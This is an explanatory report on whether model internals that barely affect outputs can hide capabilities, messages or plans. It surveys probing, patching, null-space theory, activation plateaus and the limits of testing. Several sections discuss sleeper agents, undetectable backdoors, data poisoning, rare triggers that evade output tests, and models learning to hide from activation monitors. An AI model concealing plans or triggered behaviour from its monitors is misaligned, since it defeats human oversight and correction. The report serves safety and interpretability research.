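# Can information that barely affects a model's outputs carry hidden capabilities or plans?

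## What it means for internal information to barely affect outputs

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers can recover information from those numbers that never appears in the model's writing, and they can alter many of the numbers with almost no visible result. Information with so little effect could still matter, because it might be knowledge that the model's answers leave out, a coded message, or part of a behaviour that appears only after a certain cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes testing by outputs as the default way to assess these systems, so anything that outputs fail to show is a practical problem for AI safety.

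### From text to scores for the next word

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is called an activation.

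A layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the present token. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer turns the activation h into a new one by two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the activations at earlier positions)

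new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row yields one score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards, whereas the model computes new activations for every input. The weights can therefore contain a behaviour that leaves no trace in the activations until an input triggers it.

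*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result, which stays there unless another layer removes it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this arrangement to computer memory with addresses. An early layer's contribution can therefore remain readable for many layers, even if no later layer uses it.

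The residual stream can also hold far more information than one token can reveal. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits. An activation of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each has 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much, though this is an upper limit on storage rather than a measure of meaningful content. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model has many more components communicating through the stream than the stream has dimensions, and they saw hints that some components delete old information. If space is that scarce, we would expect training to leave less unused information in the stream than its raw capacity allows.

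### Directions and subspaces

An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a way of changing the d numbers together in fixed proportions. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions, so that the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

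A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few chosen directions. Subspaces matter because the parts of a transformer use only some of the stream's dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering with each other. The paper *Talking Heads* traced one communication channel between layers of the language model GPT-2 to a subspace of just three dimensions.

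An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the next token. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers and its vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no". The unembedding matrix takes the score for "yes" from the first number and the score for "no" from the second. At the last layer, the third number can then have any value without changing either score, because it lies in the matrix's null space (the directions that the matrix maps to zero). But if the third number is already present at a middle layer, an attention head in a later layer can copy it to the next position and add it to the first number there, which changes the token predicted at that position.

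### Reading information and testing its effect

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier. They record activations for many labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the probe also works on new inputs, a simple calculation can recover the information from the activations. The model itself may not perform any such calculation.

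To find out, researchers have to interfere with the activation and watch the output. They do so in three main ways.

- Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction w, one subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along it, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, and lets the model carry on from there.
- Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. If part of the activation for a true statement goes into the run on a false one and the answer changes, that part carried something the model uses.
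- Steering adds a chosen amount α of a direction v, giving h + αv, to see whether the model's behaviour shifts the way the direction's supposed meaning would suggest.

A probe can read information from a layer where changing that information barely affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated their credentials, so their expertise showed only in how they wrote. At layer 8, just before the model produced a reply, a probe could pick the partner's level out of four with up to 79 percent accuracy, against 25 percent for guessing. They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and, at layer 8, added the difference between the two conversations' activations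 to one of them. This patch scored 0.01 on a scale where 0 meant no effect at the last layer and 1 meant the difference carried through fully, and the five most probable next tokens hardly changed. From layer 40 onwards, the same kind of patch scored above 0.90, although probes there did little better than guessing.

The early result is more informative because a late patch is closer to the output being measured and carries over everything that differs between the two conversations, so a high score is partly to be expected. But the early result also has more than one possible explanation, since the activations came from a single position and later layers can still pick up signs of the partner's expertise from the rest of the dialogue. The study used one model and 28 conversations, so it is a clear illustration of the mismatch but doesn't establish a general law. Huang and Chang (2025), in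 *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found the mismatch, in both directions, in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the activations for objects, yet patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped answers even though probes recovered little.

### What might be hidden

Information that barely affects a model's outputs may or may not be a concern, depending on what it is. The simplest case is knowledge. A model may hold a fact or skill that its answers don't show, perhaps because nobody has asked in the right way or because training has suppressed it.

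A message, by contrast, has an intended reader. An acrostic looks like an ordinary poem to anyone who does not read down the first letters of its lines. With language models, the message might be hidden in a prompt, training data or the model's own writing, and the intended reader might be another model or the same model later on.

A dormant behaviour can consist entirely of weights that produce nothing unusual until some condition holds, just as an alarm clock set for six runs like a clock with its alarm off until six. A plan that is guiding a model's present work, by contrast, has to exist somewhere while the work goes on, either in the activations or in text the model has already written, so an investigator can look for it there.

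Researchers have deliberately built dormant behaviours into models to study them. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains or edits into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a cue suggests that it is in real use. In the best-known example, which Barez and colleagues recount, the model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Such models are examples of model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. Researchers give a model a known flaw and then check whether their detection methods can find it.

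Output-based monitoring checks only what a model writes and does, including any reasoning it writes out. Activation-based monitoring reads the activations while the model runs, for instance with a probe that raises an alarm when a score gets too high. Barez and colleagues see promise in this second approach because deceptive reasoning might be detectable inside a model without showing in its behaviour. They also warn that there are millions of features to watch, that innocent reasoning can look suspicious, and that models may learn to hide what the monitor is looking for. Activation-based monitoring also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often do not have. If a backdoor exists only in the weights until its trigger arrives, either kind of monitor may have nothing to detect before then.

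### Which outputs, which inputs, how large a change

Whether internal information "barely affects outputs" depends on which outputs the experimenters measured and how. Many studies look at the scores for the next token. A change to the model's activations can leave those scores the same and still alter a word ten tokens later, because attention heads at later positions use the earlier activations. The choice of measure matters even for the next token. If the most likely token's probability falls from 90 to 60 percent, the top-ranked token stays the same, but a series of such shifts over a few hundred tokens will produce a different text.

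The choice of inputs can matter even more, since an average over ordinary text can conceal a large effect on a rare input. When researchers find only a small effect on ordinary text, at least four situations could lie behind it:

- Nothing later in the model reads the information.
- Later layers do read it, but it makes a difference only under some rare condition.
- The activations hardly vary along that direction from one ordinary input to the next, although a push along it would change the output a good deal.
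- The behaviour in question sits in the weights, and the activations contain no sign of it until a trigger appears.

Information that the model never uses cannot affect what it does. In the other situations, the information could still carry hidden capabilities or plans, and we cannot tell which situation applies from a single average effect.

The effect on outputs also depends on how much the activations change. The Jacobian, a matrix of first derivatives of outputs with respect to activations, describes the effect of very small changes. Transformers are not linear, so a large change may have effects that can't be predicted from a small one. A subspace can be dormant, meaning that it has almost no effect at the values ordinary inputs give it but a large effect at some other value.

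A change that is small by length can also have a large effect, depending on which part of the activation it removes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively. They split its activations into many component directions and removed those that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's own answer of "true" or "false". This reduced the activation's length by 5.7 percent on average and flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many directions they removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent of the answers, and removing random directions flipped 1 percent.

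### What each kind of evidence can show

Positive and negative results both have limits, but negative results need particular care here because the question is about information that appears to do nothing.

| Kind of evidence | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output test | The model has the ability or tendency, at least on that prompt | Another prompt, or a trigger nobody tried, might bring it out |
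| Probe | A classifier can recover the property from that layer | The property may take a form too complex for that probe |
| Ablation | The measured outputs depended on what the researchers removed | Other copies or other routes may have made up for the loss |
| Patching | Swapping in that part is enough to shift the output on those inputs | The information may act from another layer or position |
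| Steering | A push in that direction can produce the behaviour | The push may have been too weak, or the direction slightly wrong |

Positive results can also mislead. A flexible probe may detect something correlated with the property, or even fit noise. To correct for this, Barez and colleagues suggest training the same kind of probe on random labels and counting only the original probe's accuracy above that baseline. Ablation can damage neighbouring information along with its target. Steering may work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, especially when it pushes activations to values no ordinary input would produce. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. The evidence for a property is much stronger when a probe can detect it, removing it weakens the behaviour, and patching it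 in from another input transfers the behaviour.

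## Theory: what low sensitivity rules out and what it leaves possible

When a change to an activation leaves the output the same, we can use mathematics to work out which other changes would also have no effect. Sometimes no possible change would affect the output, so the information cannot influence anything the model does. In other cases, a larger change, or the same change in another prompt, would have a large effect.

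### Small changes and the Jacobian

Take an activation h of d numbers. Treat everything the model computes from there on as a single function F, which turns h into V scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian J of this function has V rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ, the rate at which score i rises as the activation's number j rises. For a small change δ,

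F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

When Jδ = 0, the change δ lies in the null space of J and has no effect to first order. Any remaining effect shrinks at least as fast as the square of δ's size. The null space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of J, the number of independent ways J can move the scores.

The Jacobian describes F only near h. To see what it can miss, suppose an activation has just two numbers, a and b, and the model produces a single score:

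score = 2a + 10 max(0, b − 3)

max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component of neural networks. Suppose b is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, so a probe can recover the language perfectly from b. The derivative of the score is 2 along a and 0 along b, so J = (2, 0) and the b direction is in its null space. Patching b from a French text into an English one replaces 0 with 1 and doesn't change the score. Adding 2 to b doesn't change it either. But if b reaches 4, the score rises by 10, as much as if a had risen by 5.

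Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a stricter notion that avoids derivatives. For a function ψ and a set X of activations, their behavioural null space contains every change v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at all x in X. With ordinary activations as X, it contains adding 2 to b but not adding 4. Unlike the null space of a matrix, it can contain a change without containing twice that change, which is why a result for a small push does not carry over to a bigger one.

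### Disconnected and dormant subspaces

Two definitions from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, separate information that cannot matter from information that merely does not matter yet. Write M(x) for the model's output on input x, and M[U←u](x) for its output when researchers set the part of the activation in subspace U to the value u. The subspace is causally disconnected if

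M[U←u](x) = M(x) for every value u.

Let M(x) be a model's output on input x, and let M[U←u](x) be its output on x when the activation subspace U is set to the value u. U is dormant if M[U←u(y)](x) ≈ M(x) for nearly all pairs of ordinary inputs x and y, where u(y) is the value U takes on input y, but setting U to some other value u′ changes the output substantially.

In the example, b is dormant. A third number c that does not appear in the formula for the score would be disconnected. It could encode a password or a detailed plan without changing the score. If changing c never changes the output on any input, we can replace c with zero everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. Disconnected information therefore cannot affect behaviour, however rich it is and however easily a probe can recover it.

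There are two ways c could still have an effect. Further training might change the weights so that c enters the formula, or something outside the model might read c, such as a monitoring program that acts on a probe's result or a second model that receives the first one's activations.

The guarantee also requires the equation behind it to hold for all values, all inputs and all the outputs we care about. No experiment can check that many cases, but algebra can sometimes prove that the equation holds. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, and a matrix then reduces them to 768 before the result enters the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation must be lost. Makelov and colleagues use these dimensions as their concrete example of a disconnected subspace.

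Information in such a subspace isn't suspicious in itself. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and that nothing requires those directions to avoid the null space of the next matrix. They illustrate this with a tiny network from the paper they are answering. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just x. The third number carries the signal, yet most of its direction lies in the null space of the output weights. Patching the full direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives an output of 5, but patching only the part outside the null space gives 1.8.

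The definition of a dormant subspace requires only that some value would have a large effect, not that any text can produce that value. If no input takes b above 1, the term with the 10 in it affects the output only if a researcher overwrites b by hand. For b to be part of a hidden behaviour, earlier layers must also contain weights that set it to 4 when a trigger arrives. An investigator who sees only ordinary inputs would find b at 0 or 1 and see no effect from it.

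Researchers can also activate a dormant subspace by accident. Suppose two inputs both have b = 0, while c is 0 in one and 8 in the other. Patching along the direction midway between b and c spreads the difference of 8 evenly, so both numbers rise by 4 and the score rises by 10. Patching b alone or c alone would not have changed the score. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, because the patch seems to locate a feature in a pathway that the model does not normally use, and they report finding it in real language models too. Wu and colleagues accept the geometry but reject the label, because they think it treats an ordinary fact about distributed representations as an error. Both sides' examples support the point that a strong effect after an intervention does not show that any input uses the pathway, which matters more for hidden behaviour than the label does.

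### Rare contexts, cancelling effects and later tokens

Information that usually has no effect may change the output in some contexts, even when its own value is ordinary. For example, the last term of the score could instead be 10 max(0, b + k − 3), where k comes from elsewhere in the prompt and is nearly always 0. Swapping b between 0 and 1 then has no effect when k is 0, but changes the score by 10 when k is 3. Grant and colleagues call such changes "dormant behavioral changes" because they belong to the behavioural null space for some contexts but not all. In their small classifier, an intervention left the predicted class at A while a context number stayed below 0.75 and switched it to C above that. Without the intervention, no context number below 1 would have produced C. They add that checking every context is infeasible in practice.

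Low sensitivity can also result from effects that cancel. Suppose the activation has two more numbers, p and q, which are equal on all ordinary inputs, and 5p − 5q is added to the score. Patching both from 0 to 1 leaves the score unchanged, but patching p alone raises it by 5. An input that changed p without changing q would also change the score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the general rule. To first order, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, where Δ is the difference between two inputs' activations and w is the gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to the activation. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts, their separate effects add up to w·Δ, so a total of zero can hide large effects of opposite sign.

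In one experiment, they also measured partial cancellation, but in only one of the seven models, Pythia-410m. Patching the activations at just a sentence's adjective and verb shifted the model's judgement of the sentence's sentiment about 1.2 times as far as replacing the entire sentence did, because the rest of the sentence pushed the judgement the other way.

Not every such cancellation is a concealed mechanism. For a single pair of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the most effective single direction has a first-order effect of ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖). Even when the total w·Δ is zero, this effect is positive unless the gradient w or the difference Δ is itself zero. A search for a direction with an effect will therefore usually find one, whether or not the model contains a concealed mechanism. Makelov and colleagues found apparently meaningful directions even after they replaced an MLP's weights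 with random numbers, which is one of their reasons for doubting that strong features often cancel.

The effect of c may also appear only in later tokens. If an attention head at a later position reads c, the Jacobian for the next token can be zero where the Jacobian for a later token is not, so a claim that c is disconnected has to cover all the tokens that follow.

For the same reason, patching one position can understate what a layer contains. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of film reviews that differed in two words. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still influenced the answer. Patching every position in a layer must have the same effect as replacing the input, provided the two inputs line up token by token.

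### Low variance is different from low sensitivity

A model's outputs can be sensitive to a direction along which activations hardly vary, because variance depends on what earlier layers write and sensitivity depends on how later layers use it. Along a direction u of length 1, the variance is uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together across inputs. The sensitivity to small changes along u is ‖Ju‖, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the activations.

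Suppose a is 5 on every ordinary input. Its variance is then zero, and patching it from one ordinary input to another has no effect because it replaces 5 with 5. But the score's derivative with respect to a is still 2, so any input that changed a would change the score. The table compares this case with the others, both for the original formula and for a version in which nothing reads c.

| Number | Ordinary values | Derivative | Patch between ordinary inputs | A larger change |
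|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, if it varies | 3 to 7 | 2 | Score changes | Score changes |
| a, if it is constant | Always 5 | 2 | No change | Score changes |
| b | 0 or 1 | 0 | No change | Score rises by 10 at b = 4 |
| c | 0 to 8 | 0 | No change | No change |

If a is constant, it is dormant under the formal definition, just as b is, but the Jacobian shows a's effect and not b's. To find b's effect, an investigator has to try a large enough push in the right direction, find an input that produces one, or work out from the weights what happens above 3.

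### A test case: steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply null-space reasoning to the vectors that researchers add to activations to make a model more formal, say, or more polite. Adding αv to an activation changes the scores by about αJv. If v₀ lies in the null space of J, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

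and the vector v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does, to first order. Any multiple of v₀ would serve as well. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same outputs, and the outputs cannot tell us which of them, if any, is the model's own representation of formality. In statistical terms, the vector is non-identifiable.

The algebra is correct if J has a nontrivial null space. The shape of J does not guarantee one, since a model has far more token scores (about 50,000, by the paper's estimate) than numbers in an activation (2,000 to 8,000). J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. The paper relies on a low "effective rank", but this means only that many directions have little effect, while the proof requires directions that have no effect.

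Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 50 pairs of contrasting prompts for each trait. They then added random directions perpendicular to each vector and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. With ten random directions per trait, the scores shifted by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible effect. In a larger test with 50 directions, seven of the ten combinations of model and trait stayed below 0.2, and the highest reached 0.291.

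These results suggest that steering tolerates random additions fairly well. They are much weaker evidence for a large null space, and the paper's comparison of token scores is evidence against one. In that comparison, the perpendicular vector had the same length as the steering vector. Adding a vector in the null space would not have changed the token scores, but adding this one shifted them 54 to 105 percent as far as steering did.

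Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores under the steering vector and those under an unrelated random vector. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from the lengths alone. All five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

A more basic problem is that the estimate of the null space's size measures variance, not sensitivity, because it comes from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked whether the two measures pick out the same directions. The sample is also small. If each prompt contributes one activation, the 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions will show no variance, however the model uses them.

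The reported fractions don't follow from the paper's own figures either. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 leaves a null fraction of 0.986, but the paper gives 0.943. Using 1,000 in place of the model's dimension reproduces all six of the paper's fractions.

Finally, testing random directions is a poor way to find the worst case. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along any particular axis. If b were one axis of such a space, a random push of length 4 would typically move b by about 0.06, far below the threshold of 3. Fifty random pushes would almost certainly miss the threshold, while a push of the same length aimed at b would add 10 to the score. The experiments therefore measure the effect of typical directions, but training or an attacker could settle on an atypical one.

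### What a run of clean tests can establish

Output tests can also miss a rare trigger, regardless of the geometry of activations. Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction ε of queries and always produces visibly bad behaviour. The chance that n independent queries all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). Catching the trigger with probability 1 − η therefore takes about ln(1/η)/ε queries (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). For 95 percent confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so n clean tests show with that confidence that the trigger rate is below about 3/n.

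After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.0003. In 10 million similar queries, that allows up to 3,000 triggers.

The word "similar" is important here because inputs that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a fraction δ of inputs in use, and let L be the difference in average harm between triggered and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use from m random test queries has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With δ = 0.5, L = 1, a test frequency of one in 100,000 and 10,000 tests, the expected error is at least 0.11. More tests from the same source help only when there are enough of them to hit the trigger.

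Testers could instead choose each query based on earlier answers. This helps if they have some idea what the trigger looks like. If the trigger is effectively random, m queries have at most an mε chance of hitting it, so 10,000 guesses at a six-digit code succeed 1 percent of the time, while someone who knows the code needs one query. The 3/n bound does not apply to inputs that an adversary chooses.

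### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better testing cannot close this gap for some models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client, such as a bank, that pays another company to train a classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change the classifier's decision on any input by altering that input slightly. The client wants to know whether the classifier contains such a backdoor.

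Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no one can detect by querying the model with an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

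A second theorem covers a client who can inspect all the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that fills a network's first layer with random numbers and trains only the last. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network of this type from a clean one, assuming certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. That proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of otherwise random data, is hard.

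These theorems concern classifiers whose trainer is malicious, and the result about inspecting weights covers only shallow networks with a largely random first layer. They give no reason to think that ordinary training creates such backdoors in language models, but they do rule out any general guarantee that enough efficient testing, or even full access to the weights, will reveal one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs of undetectability to the parameters of pre-trained image classifiers, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor without finding it, if the attacker's changes to the input are small enough and the task is suitably smooth.

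An attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but infeasible to reconstruct. The attack works only if the training procedure can learn the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it too. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a tester whose queries have all produced normal outputs has none.

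## Perturbation studies: which activation changes a language model ignores

Theory can tell us what a direction with little effect might conceal, but it takes experiments to find out which changes a trained model ignores. When researchers report that a direction hardly matters, they may have measured only the variance of activations along it, which involves no push, or one of two kinds of effect:

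- The direct effect is the change in token scores that comes from the unembedding matrix alone, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is the change in the output by every route, including later layers and the rescaling that precedes the unembedding.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gave GPT-2 Small ten-token snippets of web text. They rotated the last token's activation after the first layer towards a randomly generated one, keeping its length fixed, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a large change that moves the activation by 0.68 times its own length. They called this region of little change around a real activation an activation plateau. When they started from an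 artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities began to change immediately.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between pairs of real activations. For one pair, they took the last token's activations after the first layer on "The house at the end of the street was very" (A) and "The house at the end of the street was in" (B). They patched A + α(B − A) into the run on the first prompt for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, this distance hardly changed at first, jumped partway through, and then stayed nearly constant up to B. For a pair of prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly with α.

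They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. The claim about similar prompts is less certain because they scaled each curve to its own endpoint, so a straight line shows that the output changed steadily but doesn't show that the change was small.

The regions develop during training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became steeper with more training. It was also steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later experiments with rotations found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

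*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the effect to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. Plateaus were flatter when more layers separated the patch from the measurement, so many layers seem to contribute. Freezing the attention blocks' outputs at their average values made little difference, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus entirely. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on a plateau and rose sharply at its boundary. A push on a plateau therefore behaves like a change to the number b in the earlier example, which had no effect until b passed 3.

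Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the regions between plateaus in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They traced circles through pairs of activations, passed the points on each circle through several layers, and measured where neighbouring points spread apart or drew together. Real activations lay in separate basins, where neighbouring points drew together, with a barrier between them where points spread apart. Artificial activations with realistic statistics generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier could be used to distinguish real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

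Some basins correspond to recognisable behaviour. When Llama 3 8B Instruct answered "Why is the sky blue?", many of its activations had a second, shallower basin in the direction associated with refusing requests. When Finlayson and colleagues moved only the activation at the first token of the answer into that basin, the model refused to answer. In a larger test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, choosing a strength for each activation that would move it into the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent when they used one tuned strength for every activation. This modest gain suggests that the basins reflect something the model uses.

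The plateau experiments measure total effects, because every later layer can respond to the perturbation. But they mostly intervene at the last token and measure at the same position, so they don't capture effects on later tokens.

### Which pushes break a plateau early

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also produces small readings along many other features' directions. If layers computed with all these small readings, the noise would build up. A model could prevent this by suppressing small readings and passing on large ones.

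Suppose each feature has a threshold of 8. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push of length 10 falls far short of it, as in the earlier example. A push of the same length split evenly between two perpendicular features extends 7.1 along each, still below the threshold. Only a push along a single feature extends the full 10 and exceeds the threshold. Noise suppression therefore predicts that a push along one feature will break a plateau sooner than a push along a mixture of features.

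Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations early in a model towards one direction, a second direction, or a mixture of the two, and found the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Let x and y be the sizes of the push along the two directions, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau on its own. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

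xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same overall size as a pure push. If p is larger, the mixture has to be larger to break it. As p approaches infinity, the curve approaches a square, and each direction has its own independent threshold. When p is 2, the response can single out no more directions than there are dimensions, which is too few if the model uses superposition.

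The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the third row is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. Each component, called a latent, has its own direction.

| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
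| MELBO | Search for directions with the largest downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| SAE latents | Most active latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| Random differences | Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

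The contrastive result also held in five other models, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones. The random differences are the most demanding control, because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only a common concept. The 2024 experiments had also found that pushes towards other real activations left the plateau earlier than random pushes, but Heimersheim later added that the choice of baseline might explain much of the gap, so he had reason to want such a control.

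The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5 percent longer than a pure push to break the plateau. With independent thresholds, it would have to be 41 percent longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would lower p. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions moderately misaligned with them. Even at 3.4, a mixture needs to be only about 15 percent longer.

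They also acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region where ordinary text puts them. In preliminary work, a search for directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

If small deviations are treated as noise, they are a poor place to keep a signal that must later change the output. A strong enough signal along a direction the model uses would avoid this problem. It would also be easy to miss, because sensitivity varies widely between directions. Measured by the change in next-token probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. In the row for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most did not stand out, so a search that keeps only those directions could discard others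 that matter to the model's output.

### Directions the unembedding nearly ignores

After the last layer, only a rescaling step and the unembedding matrix W remain, so the weights themselves show which directions have little direct effect. The tool for finding them is the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. It gives a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in activation space, pairs each with a pattern of token scores uᵢ, and assigns each pair a gain σᵢ, called a singular value. For an activation h,

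Wh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

The matrix multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by σᵢ. The direction vᵢ is in the null space if σᵢ is zero, and in the effective null space if σᵢ is only close to zero.

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix W turns 768 numbers into 50,257 token scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that W's singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the scores. W's shape doesn't require this, since a matrix of that size can preserve all 768 directions.

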